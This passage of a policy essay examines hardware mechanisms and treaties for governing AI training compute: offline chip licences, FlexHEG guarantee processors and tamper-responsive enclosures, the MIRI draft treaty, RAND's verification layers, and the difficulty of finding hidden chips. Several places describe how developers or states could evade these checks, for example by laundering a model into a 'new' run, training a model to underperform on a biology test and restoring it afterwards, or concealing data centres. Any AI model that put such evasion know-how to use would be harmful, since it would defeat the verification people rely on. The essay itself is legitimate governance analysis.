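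Disconnecting the data centre from outside networks helps against some of these features and not others:

| Feature | What activates it | Does disconnection protect the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | A request from an outside server | Yes, though silence may look like smuggling |
| Remote shutdown | A command from outside | Yes, unless someone can deliver the command on site |
| Offline licence | The absence of a new licence | No, the chip slows or stops when the old one runs out |
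| Signed firmware update | Installation of the update | Only if the chip keeps working with old firmware |

The offline licence troubles buyers most because they must keep asking for permission, and it is also one of the more useful mechanisms for limiting training. CNAS's security module would have a similar effect.

An American official could refuse to renew a chip's licence because a company had started a training run above an agreed limit, or because the United States and China were in a crisis over Taiwan. The chip would stop in either case. A promise to use this power only for safety may be sincere, but a buyer in China has to consider future American governments as well as the one that made the promise. The essayist Zilan Qian has argued more broadly that safety concerns can lend legitimacy to American dominance, but the trust problem exists even if those concerns are entirely genuine.

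A location check is less dangerous than a kill switch, and its supporters can fairly object to the comparison. If the check uses separate open software that only signs a reply, a buyer can confirm much of what it does. But a buyer who cannot inspect the rest of the chip has only the seller's word that it has no other hidden functions. The check also reveals the chips' location to a foreign government, which a military user would want to prevent even if nobody could turn the chips off.

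Countries friendly to the US have similar worries. CSIS mentions that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or dropped purchases of the American F-35 fighter, partly over fears of US control through its software. It also presents the H20 dispute as an example of how embedded security features can provoke a backlash. This slightly overstates the case, since nobody had shown that the H20 contained such features, and the proposals in Congress and an unproved suspicion were enough to provoke the backlash.

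### Would China accept verification on equal terms?

Some leading Chinese scientists have supported rules based on compute. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers issued a joint statement in Beijing at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability, and international audits to check whether each country's rules met a common standard. At a meeting in Venice that September, the group called for research into verification methods that protect privacy.

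These proposals would apply to both American and Chinese developers, but they fall short of agreement to a licensing chip. The scientists did not settle who should hold the keys to any hardware, and they were not speaking for the Chinese government.

Chinese officials have been much vaguer. In his comment on the RTX chip, Lin opposed "discriminatory practices against specific countries" and said China was willing to continue dialogue with all parties. In November 2026, The Business Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that Chinese and US officials were expected to hold their first AI dialogue over safety issues, and that their disagreement over access to chips might affect it. In their comments on the chip disputes, Chinese officials neither proposed a way to verify training nor ruled one out.

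The statements can be read in two ways. On the first reading, China objects to any outside control or monitoring of the chips it uses, whoever runs it and even if its rivals accept the same inspection. The CAC gave this reading some support by treating tracking, as well as shutdown, as a security risk. The laws it cited could also complicate a neutral system, because information about Chinese data centres would leave the country whether it went to Nvidia or to an international inspectorate.

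The other reading is that China objects to control by the United States and American companies. This fits more of what Chinese officials have said. They complained about discrimination, coercion and the reach of American law, and they used nearly identical language about a tracking bill, a ban on selling factory equipment and a rule about cloud customers. Only the tracking bill might put anything in a chip, so a general dislike of hardware governance cannot explain all three complaints. The reported interest in the H200 also suggests that a possible hidden feature did not rule out buying the chip, at least for civilian users.

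The evidence therefore favours the second reading, but it doesn't show that China would accept a reciprocal scheme. Complaints about discrimination are routine in trade disputes and easy to make. An agreement would require China to open its own data centres to checks. It might also preserve an American lead if the limit took effect while American companies had the stronger models.

None of the American measures that Chinese officials were reacting to would have given China a share in the keys, a right to inspect the design or a comparable check on chips in the United States. China's rejection of those measures is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to an open design such as FlexHEG, which both sides could audit and whose rules neither government could change alone.

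## FlexHEG, a design meant for rules that several states agree

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is a proposal to seal AI chips in protective enclosures, each with a small extra processor that monitors what the chip does and can enforce rules on it. Several states would jointly control the rules, and all of them could inspect the design. It comes closer than the American schemes to meeting China's objection to foreign control, because the same rule could bind data centres in Texas and Shanghai.

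### From the 2024 memo to the 2025 reports

The original idea came from David Dalrymple, then at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024), set two requirements. Any workable way for an owner to get round the check must permanently destroy the chip, and decision-makers must be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The hope was that such chips could check compliance on the spot, which would make chip registries, location tracking and human inspections unnecessary.

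*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described a fuller design the same month. Onni Aarne and James Petrie had already worked on tools for American export policy. Aarne co-wrote CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, and Petrie wrote the minimal firmware design for offline licensing. FlexHEG reuses the operating licence from that work but can give several parties a say over it.

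ARIA then commissioned a three-part series, dated April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) works out the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how states might use FlexHEG.

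In the series, Petrie and colleagues gave up part of the original ambition, concluding that a chip probably could not check every relevant rule by itself. Malicious intent does not show up in a computation, and researchers cannot yet define many safety properties precisely. Complete trust in the enclosure would also be unjustified until it had been widely used. Early versions would therefore need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a registry of owners and locations. These changes make the proposal more believable, but also more intrusive and closer to Shavit's.

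### The guarantee processor

The extra processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre. Petrie and Aarne favour what they call an interlock, in which all data and instructions must pass through the guarantee processor to reach the chip. An owner might fool a sensor attached to the side of the machine by feeding it false signals, but could not so easily hide work from a device that handles all the chip's traffic.

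The most secure place for the guarantee processor is on the AI chip itself, but putting it there needs the chipmaker's help and years of preparation. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest starting with the network card, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the cluster and which a company other than the chipmaker could replace. A guarantee processor there could monitor traffic between servers directly, but it would have to read the chip's memory through a connection that a skilled attacker might be able to falsify.

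The guarantee processor must also determine what the chip is computing. In the version Petrie and Aarne most want to develop, the developer's software reports each operation as it happens, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers or sending the result to another chip. The guarantee processor recomputes randomly chosen pieces and compares its results with the chip's. Ideally, it would have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to repeat the work of one of that chip's 192 processing units.

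FlexHEG would check a training run from inside the machine as it happens, so the developer would not have to hand over a training transcript. Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors would retrain parts of the model afterwards. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each FlexHEG chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of declarations a second, or a gigabyte a second for a cluster of 100,000 chips. The processors would have to summarise these records during the run, and nobody has yet shown how to do this for most kinds of rule.

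Workload classification would use fewer resources and require no declarations, but a developer who can test the classifier could keep altering a forbidden job until it passes.

### The enclosure

The owner keeps the chip in their own building and can try to open it. A tamper-evident enclosure may be enough if the aim is to verify past behaviour and the owner fears being caught. But a state that has decided to break a treaty openly won't care about leaving traces. To hold that state to a rule, the enclosure has to respond to tampering automatically, before the state can disable the guarantee processor.

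One way to do this is to run a mesh of fine wires through the walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, which battery-powered sensors detect. The device would then erase its secret keys and might also destroy the AI chip. For instance, it could discharge a large capacitor into the chip or use a small electrical pulse to ignite nanothermite, a material that burns very hot.

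An AI chip is much harder to seal than a small security chip. The enclosure has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat, and AI hardware often breaks. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Technicians can't keep opening the enclosure for repairs, because it is meant to stay sealed. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing spare chips inside, so that the group of chips can keep working after a few failures.

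In April 2025 only four products, all security processors, held the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard for tamper protection. Petrie and Aarne think a determined state could probably break even the best current enclosures, but they could not estimate the cost per device. This cost matters because a spy may need to open only one device to steal a model's weights, while a secret frontier training run would need thousands of altered devices.

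### Counting a training run across many chips

Inspecting one chip gives little information about the size of a training run, because each chip in a large cluster does ordinary-looking arithmetic. The guarantee processors therefore have to share information. Before a job starts, the developer declares which chips will communicate. The guarantee processors exchange encryption keys with the devices on that list, so no other device can read the traffic or impersonate a member of the cluster.

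Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between H100s would take roughly 3% of each chip's computing power, while encrypting only traffic to the wider network would take about 0.5%. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption instead.

Once the links are secure, the processors can count FLOP together. Each keeps a log with a separate count for every chip whose work may have influenced the data it holds, and attaches this log to any data it sends. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log and keeps the higher count for chips already listed.

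The separate lines prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends the result back. If the chips passed along only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate lines, A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the right total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

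A developer could still try to evade the limit by training a model to just under it, saving the model, and loading it into a "new" run disguised as training data. To stop this, an auditor could inspect incoming data and publish its hash, the short fingerprint that Shavit also uses. The guarantee processor would accept only data with a matching hash. Alternatively, the rule could require a delay between runs. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in stages would take about two and a half years.

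The count can also miss work spent on failed attempts. If a hundred chips each attempt a problem and 99 of them fail and discard their results without sending anything, their work may never enter the log of the chip that uses the successful attempt. Petrie and Aarne mention this in a footnote, but the gap could be large for reinforcement learning, where models often learn from a selection of their own attempts.

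### Who can change the rules

The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, and the processor accepts new firmware only if enough authorised parties have signed it. In this *k*-of-*n* scheme, *n* parties hold keys and any *k* of them can approve an update. If seven states hold keys and five must sign, no state can impose a rule alone, and any three can block one. Small adjustments, such as moving a compute threshold within an agreed range, could need fewer signatures than replacing the firmware completely. An update can also change who holds the keys, so control over the list of keyholders may matter more than control over any single rule.

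An owner who dislikes an update could refuse to install it. The design therefore allows for an operating licence that each device must renew, perhaps every three months. The licence specifies the oldest firmware version still allowed. If the licence expires or the firmware is too old, the guarantee processor blocks the chip. The owner can carry the licence in by hand, so the data centre doesn't need to be online. A shorter licence period brings new rules into force sooner but makes the owner more dependent on the issuer.

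A buyer in China would have the same objection to this as to any offline licence. Petrie and colleagues propose a partial remedy, a "baseline ruleset" of uses that nobody can revoke. For example, a chip with an expired licence might still work in a small cluster or run particular models that the states had approved as safe. But then nobody could force owners to install a fix if someone found a loophole in these permissions. It is also hard to decide how much the baseline should allow, because a generous one makes the other rules easy to ignore and a strict one gives the owner little protection.

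### Why rival states would have to inspect it

Within one country, a regulator can often rely on a cloud company to report what its customers do. The United States and China may have no third party that both would trust to look that closely at their AI projects. The flexHEG device is meant to fill that role, which works only if neither government suspects the other of controlling it.

That is why the guarantee processor is meant to be open source. It can be small and simple compared with an AI chip, so its makers could publish the plans without revealing Nvidia's trade secrets. Each state could then scan randomly chosen processors and compare them with the plans.

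Published plans may still contain a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. They suggest that rival states design parts of the system together, so that each side has to justify its choices to the other. If the states cannot cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors gave the same output. One bloc's enclosure could also be placed inside the other's.

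Factories would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in a thousand, including detailed imaging of the chip. If someone slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, this testing would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. For 100 doctored devices, the chance falls to about 10%. Sampling is therefore more useful against a large secret training project than against spies who need only a few compromised machines. They also propose factory cameras, independent testers and random allocation of devices to buyers.

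FlexHEG needs a high standard of security because its main adversaries are states. A company that tampers with its chips has to keep the secret among a few employees, any of whom might report it, but a government can assign hundreds of specialists to the attack and may have helped design the device.

Openness addresses part of the trust problem that the H20 dispute exposed. A Chinese owner could check the guarantee processor and review anything it was about to send out. But the AI chip next to it could remain proprietary, and if that chip came from Nvidia, the owner would still have to consider that it might contain a hidden shutdown circuit.

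### Working through a compute limit with a safety test

Suppose the participating states agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ FLOP unless the model has passed a named test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Petrie and colleagues propose rules of this kind. At the chip speed in the earlier inspection example, a developer with 12,700 H100s would reach the limit in about 90 days. The process might go as follows:

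1. The states sign a firmware update containing the threshold, the hash of the test and the pass mark. Every guarantee processor in the cluster installs it.
2. The developer declares the cluster. The guarantee processors exchange keys and set their counts to zero.
3. During training, each processor counts its own chip's FLOP and merges the counts that arrive with data from other chips. On average, each chip would contribute about 7.9 × 10²¹ FLOP by the time the run reached the limit.
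4. Shortly before the limit, perhaps at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the processors pause the run. The sealed chips run the test on the actual model, so the developer can't substitute a weaker one.
5. If the model passes, the processors sign a certificate and training continues. If it fails, they block any operation that would take the total past 10²⁶.

The other states need to learn very little:

| Information | What the developer sees | What the other states see |
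|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | Everything | Nothing |
| Training data | Everything | Nothing, unless an auditor has to check samples |
| Compute used | The exact count | Whether it exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Test questions | Nothing | Everything, for the states that wrote the test |
| Test result | Pass or fail | Pass or fail |

The exception for training data exists because of the laundering problem. Auditors need to look at some of the incoming data to confirm that it does not conceal an earlier model. The waiting period would avoid this but would add months of delay.

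The consequences of a breach depend on how the states have configured the devices. Under the enforced rule above, the chips would stop the forbidden run. In a verification-only scheme, the developer could continue the run without a certificate, and the other states would have to respond by imposing sanctions or abandoning the limit too. Someone who opened an enclosure would lose the keys needed to produce certificates, and perhaps the chip.

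The test is the weakest step. A developer might train a model to do badly on questions about dangerous biology, then restore its abilities afterwards. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, but Petrie and colleagues call designing tests that withstand such tricks a very difficult open problem. The FLOP limit is easier to state precisely, although a developer could partly get round it by combining several specialised models, each trained below the limit. Petrie and colleagues expect the combination to perform worse than a single large model and suggest lower thresholds to compensate.

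Someone could also move a finished model off the flexHEG devices and train it further on ordinary chips. To prevent this, the guarantee processors could encrypt the weights so that only approved flexHEG devices can run them. Petrie and colleagues call this "controlled deployment". The rule would then cover use as well as training, but a single theft of the weights would defeat it for that model.

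### Other international uses

Aarne and Petrie distinguish between putting flexHEG on selected chips and putting it on all new data-centre AI chips. Selected chips are enough for some purposes, such as when a government worried about terrorists requires flexHEG on chips going to risky buyers and uses it to check the chips' location or withhold licences. This is close to today's export controls, and Aarne and Petrie expect it to be among the earliest uses of the technology. It would not let the chip detect malicious use in general, because the same search for software flaws can help someone repair a system or attack it.

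To reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems, states could verify how developers trained and tested their largest models. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a rule that developers devote a minimum amount of compute to supervising each model in use. Developers could choose how to supervise their models, but could not gain an advantage by skipping supervision.

Some of the military uses are more speculative. A laboratory with dangerous biological data might prove that it had analysed the data without training a powerful AI model on it. A government might want to prove, for example, that its drones need human approval to fire. But a rival would have to be sure that nobody could swap the flexHEG chip for an ordinary one in wartime, and the chip may be unable to detect whether its drone is dropping packages or bombs.

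The most ambitious uses concern the balance of power. States could cap training compute so that none gets too far ahead, or require the leader to share access to its best models through controlled deployment. Aarne and Petrie even consider giving each bloc the ability to disable much of the other's AI compute by refusing to renew licences. This mutual kill switch would satisfy a demand for equal treatment, but after the H20 dispute it is hard to imagine either government accepting it except in an emergency.

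Petrie and colleagues also report a simple game-theoretic model in which states would keep to a broad agreement if cheating gave a state no more than a 75% chance of winning an AI race, racing carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and states valued winning at less than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. These figures are near the break-even point. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for staying in the agreement. A government that was more confident of winning, or thought catastrophe less likely, would have a reason to leave.

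### Chips without the feature

A flexHEG rule can't stop a training run on chips that lack flexHEG. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing data-centre AI chips, based on manufacturers' records and any government registries. Owners would return some of these chips for refitting, and inspectors would check that nobody was assembling the rest into large unregistered clusters. A treaty could forbid unregistered clusters above a certain size. It would also need inspections at chip factories to check that they weren't secretly making chips without flexHEG.

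States could start from something like the American export category 3A090 to decide which chips the rules cover. Aarne and Petrie take that category as evidence that a workable definition is possible, though they don't propose copying its thresholds. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, because a developer would need so many that the purchases would be easy to notice.

Petrie and Aarne estimate the delay that worried Heim at 3.7 to 7.9 years, from when a manufacturer starts work on a built-in version until chips without it no longer matter for frontier training. Retrofitting existing chips could be faster. It might also be the only way to cover countries that cannot buy Nvidia's latest products, including China, because flexHEG would have to fit the chips their developers use.

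Even then, a country that can make its own AI chips could leave the agreement by producing chips without flexHEG. This would take time, giving the other countries a chance to respond. FlexHEG would still leave a lot of work for inspectors and intelligence agencies, as Shavit's scheme would.

### Control over the signing keys

Whoever controls the updates can set the rules that chips enforce, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system of this kind could be badly abused. Their main answer is to require several major states to sign updates, so that the others could block a rule that served only one of them. They also point out that states can use flexHEG for verification alone, without forced updates or the power to stop a chip.

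The first answer works only while the signers have different interests. Five allied governments could approve a rule aimed at a sixth, and an owner outside the signing group would have no vote. The original plan guarded against this by permanently limiting what future rules could contain. Petrie and colleagues now think such a limit is probably not feasible in early versions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for firmware to detect one, and even then the states in charge might not want to restrict themselves.

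Requiring broad consent creates a different danger. If one state secretly discovered a way to bypass the rules on many devices, it could refuse to sign the update that fixed the flaw and train models the rules forbid while the other states remained bound. Requiring fewer signatures would reduce this risk but make it easier for a majority to act against a minority.

The same hardware could serve a single government. Petrie and colleagues say that anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could hold the power to set rules, and that the first set of rules would normally be installed at the factory. A manufacturer could therefore ship the device with the US Commerce Department as its only authorised signer. Aarne and Petrie note that a mechanism doesn't need international trust to enforce one country's export controls, though openness might still help sales. Petrie and colleagues expect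 American export rules to help create demand for the early versions, before governments adapt them for joint use.

The answer to this objection is therefore more political than technical. Unlike a closed chip with a single American key, FlexHEG makes shared control possible, but states would have to insist on it before accepting the chips. Verification-only devices are safer for a state that fears being outvoted, but they give a weaker guarantee against a developer willing to break the rules and be caught.

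### Development and funding

The 2024 memo set a goal of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 and said that one or more funders would probably open calls soon. That August, Petrie and colleagues described work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts. Each unit would cost less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. By the following April, a prototype could take high-resolution power measurements, which is far less than checking a training run operation by operation.

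In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described flexHEG devices as conceptual and recommended pursuing offline licensing and fixed sets of chips in parallel to reduce risks sooner. Ansari's April 2026 review also rated on-chip metering and tamper-resistant off-switches as needing research and development.

Petrie and Aarne reply that much of the necessary technology exists in some form. Open-source security processors are available, network cards already encrypt traffic, and other industries use tamper-resistant enclosures. Their plan is for an outside group to combine and extend these, at a cost of $10 million to $100 million. The estimates for its four projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years:

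| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 person-years |
| Accurate record of a chip's operations | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checks of the rules | 14 person-years or more |

This sum is small compared with the cost of a frontier data centre, so money alone need not prevent a serious attempt. Cooperation from chipmakers and data-centre operators may be harder to get, because the device has to fit into expensive machines without slowing or breaking them. Petrie and Aarne would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, or 5% where regulations demanded it.

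They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. But they estimated that deployment would take two to four years if the parts were easy to integrate with existing hardware. A project started in April 2025 would therefore have been ready between 2027 and 2029, or later if chipmakers had to redesign their products.

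## Treaty proposals to cap or halt large training runs

Even on Petrie and Aarne's shortest estimate, FlexHEG chips would take almost four years to replace older ones in frontier training. A government that wanted a limit sooner would have to enforce it on ordinary chips, and most people who have drafted treaties plan for this. They would rely on inspectors, cameras and a list of where the chips are until features inside chips have been built and tested, and would then use those features.

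The main example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation MIRI. It contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would postpone, possibly for decades, the creation of superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues believe that building superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it could kill everyone.

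### Where the limits would fall

The draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could train with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if they had approval and accepted monitoring, and could train below that range without restriction. The treaty would separately cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People already have copies of many of these models, so a treaty can only try to stop large modifications to them.

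These limits are low. The draft would ban training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU AI Act adds duties. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is already over the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a level below where they expect danger because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because they wanted some margin for better algorithms.

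A developer in the middle band would have to show inspectors all of its training code and data before starting. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors could not take data away, but the developer would still give up far more secrecy than under FlexHEG, which uses chips in place of human inspectors and is meant to keep code and weights hidden from other states.

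Hardware could enforce only part of this agreement, however well it worked. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so they would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Chips cannot detect when someone thinks of a better algorithm, so states would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The draft puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, which makes such monitoring conceivable, but it is probably the hardest part of the plan to accept in a country that values open research.

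### Bringing the chips to known sites

Within 120 days after the proposed agreement takes effect, each state would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this would affect few hobbyists. The rule is much stricter than the American remote-access rule, under which a data centre can give Chinese companies the equivalent of about 760 H100s before its supplier needs a licence.

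Companies would keep ownership of their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was and admit inspectors. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. States would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that owners could not hide good chips by reporting them as scrap.

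The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that someone outside the system with 16 H100s running very efficiently would reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week and the upper limit of 10²⁴ in two years. Several owners might also pool their chips over a network, so the draft defines a cluster partly by its memory and the speed of its connections. Even so, its drafters expect that clusters of under 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

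Scher and colleagues considered relying on chip features but decided that, for now, chips must either be kept at known sites or be destroyed. More than a year after CNAS's 2024 report estimated how long secure mechanisms would take to develop, they knew of no significant progress and still put the better versions two to five years away. They thought that refitting existing chips might then take another year or two, provided that inspectors already knew where the chips were. Even a plan that ends with remote monitoring has to start with the register, because an owner whose chips nobody knows about can decline the new firmware.

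### Checking use without special chips

Once the chips are at known sites, inspectors mainly have to tell whether the chips are running existing models (inference) or training new ones. The draft allows several methods: permanent on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and rerunning some of the owner's declared work. It also allows on-chip mechanisms, including ones that could switch chips off remotely. But under the draft, inspectors are expected to come first, because owners could probably get round the monitoring features in current chips.

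*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier catalogue from MIRI, describes one of the simpler methods, a version of RAND's fixed set that uses wiring instead of a new chip feature. Each set might hold 128 chips. Its link to everything else could carry a model's answers but would be too slow for the updates that chips exchange during large-scale training. Inspectors would need physical access to check the connections, but would not need to see the owner's code.

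Better decentralised training would defeat this method and other limits on networking. The 2025 draft tries to prevent this by restricting research into such training, so one of the physical checks depends on monitoring researchers, which is much harder.

If inspectors cannot tell what a site is doing, the owner has to turn it off, and inspectors then only have to confirm that it stays off. This works with any chip, however old or insecure, but it is very expensive because a frontier data centre earns nothing while idle. Much of the value of a reliable chip feature would therefore be economic, because more chips could stay on with fewer foreign inspectors in the building. This might determine whether governments would sign an agreement, or how long they would tolerate it.

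The draft also permits lighter checks at sensitive sites, such as data centres run by intelligence agencies. Neither government seems likely to sign without such an exception. But a military data centre is an obvious place to hide a forbidden run, and its operators would be best able to defeat automated monitoring. The drafters acknowledge that unequal checks could damage the agreement if other members thought them unfair.

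### Six layers of verification

Inspectors can make mistakes and chips can have back doors, so states would be safer with several independent ways to catch a treaty violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, describes six. It focuses on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

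| Layer | Can it work with existing chips? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Only if those features are secure enough; otherwise owners must replace the chips | One side has to trust the other's supplier |
| Taps on the network between chips | Yes, though the strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip | Nobody has shown how to match the traffic to a claimed job in every case |
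| Sensors for power and similar signals | Yes | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Yes | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Yes | Staff may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Yes | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

Five of the six layers could therefore work without special features in the AI chip, although two of those five need new equipment around it. Baker and colleagues give FlexHEG as an example of a network tap. They think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and they outline a plausible answer to each problem they identified. But they expect that states could evade all the technical layers until research advances substantially. A government could start soonest on the layers that depend on people, though their effectiveness is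 the hardest to predict.

The sensor layer works somewhat like an audit. Inspectors use power consumption and similar measurements to estimate how much computing a site's chips did. The owner declares what jobs the chips ran, and inspectors spot-check the declarations on a trusted computer, much as in Shavit's scheme. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the computing, too little is left over for a secret training run. The estimate has to be accurate, though, and Ansari found no published study of how often detection based on power use misclassifies other work as AI training.

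Baker and colleagues divide verification into three tasks. States have to check that declared models and test results are genuine, that known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A chip that signs an accurate record of its work helps with the first two tasks, but it does very little to reveal an undeclared data centre, particularly if the chips inside are old or disconnected.

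### What eight proposals rely on

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Ben Harack and colleagues for Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, also combines chip features with older methods. It does not set a compute threshold. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in that report and seven other proposals. They list the report's measures as including inspectors, cameras, devices on and off the chip, offline licensing, satellites and whistleblowers, but not export controls.

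Their tables give a rough idea of how much the whole field depends on special chips:

| Measure | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Register of chip locations | 7 |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 |
| On-chip verification | 4 |
| Kill switches | 4 |
| Offline licensing through firmware | 3 |
| Export controls on AI chips | 3 |

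This is a count of ideas, and two of the eight proposals are by overlapping groups at MIRI, so it doesn't measure support for each idea. It does suggest that treaty designers consider knowing where chips are and being able to visit them more basic than any mechanism inside the chip. Offline licensing, which has had much attention in American export policy, appears in fewer than half the proposals.

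### The problem of hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three problems. States must stop anyone from using monitored chips to break the agreement, get newly made chips into monitored sites, and find existing chips that owners have hidden. They find that the search for hidden chips is the first of these to fail as a violation requires less computing.

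The other two problems are more manageable because inspectors start with chips or factories they already know about. They can monitor every declared chip, whatever the threshold is, and cut power to a whole site as a last resort. They can also track new chips from the few factories able to make them. This part of the argument is a little generous, since Koopmanschap and Barten largely assume that the monitoring proposed in the MIRI draft would work. They also do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

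The evidence on hidden sites is more concrete. The research group Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company documents to catalogue frontier data centres, and identified sites housing about three million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so governments with access to sales records and intelligence agencies should do better. Many of the remaining chips have known owners, but sales records may not show which building a chip is in.

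Satellites can reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, by their cooling equipment. A site of that size may cover only about 2,000 square metres but need rows of cooling towers, which are rare on small buildings. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre shipping container.

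The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single study of an automatic classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small number, and trained analysts might find sites that the classifier could not. But the owners in the study may not have been trying to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state making a serious effort might conceal a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

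Electricity records would help, but other buildings use steady power too, including factories and cryptocurrency mines. There are also far more small sites to check than large ones. Estimates cited in the taxonomy put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s. These estimates include only buildings already identified as data centres.

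A hidden stock of AI chips would shrink over time if inspectors tracked all new chips, because the chips usually last only a few years and nobody could add to the stock or replace those that failed. The agreement would therefore be most vulnerable at the start, before inspectors had found the old chips.

### How long a forbidden run would take

Whether a hidden site of 10,000 chips matters depends on the limit that states have agreed. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed. The earlier inspection and FlexHEG examples assumed about 2.5 times as much, and so did the calculation behind the 16-chip rule, but chips in real training spend some of their time waiting for data. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes

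10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

That is 29 days on 100,000 chips, or 290 days on 10,000. The same calculation gives the times for other limits:

| Size of the run | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
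| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |

Proposals that cap the size of training runs set different limits. The MIRI draft forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets the cap at 10²⁵. Two 2025 proposals, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, allow runs of up to 10²⁷.

A developer with 10,000 hidden chips would need more than nine months to exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. During that time, a satellite might spot the site or an employee might report it. A developer with 1,000 chips would need eight years, by which time the chips would probably have worn out. States could therefore enforce this cap reasonably well by finding the large sites and monitoring what they do, possibly without any special feature in the chips.

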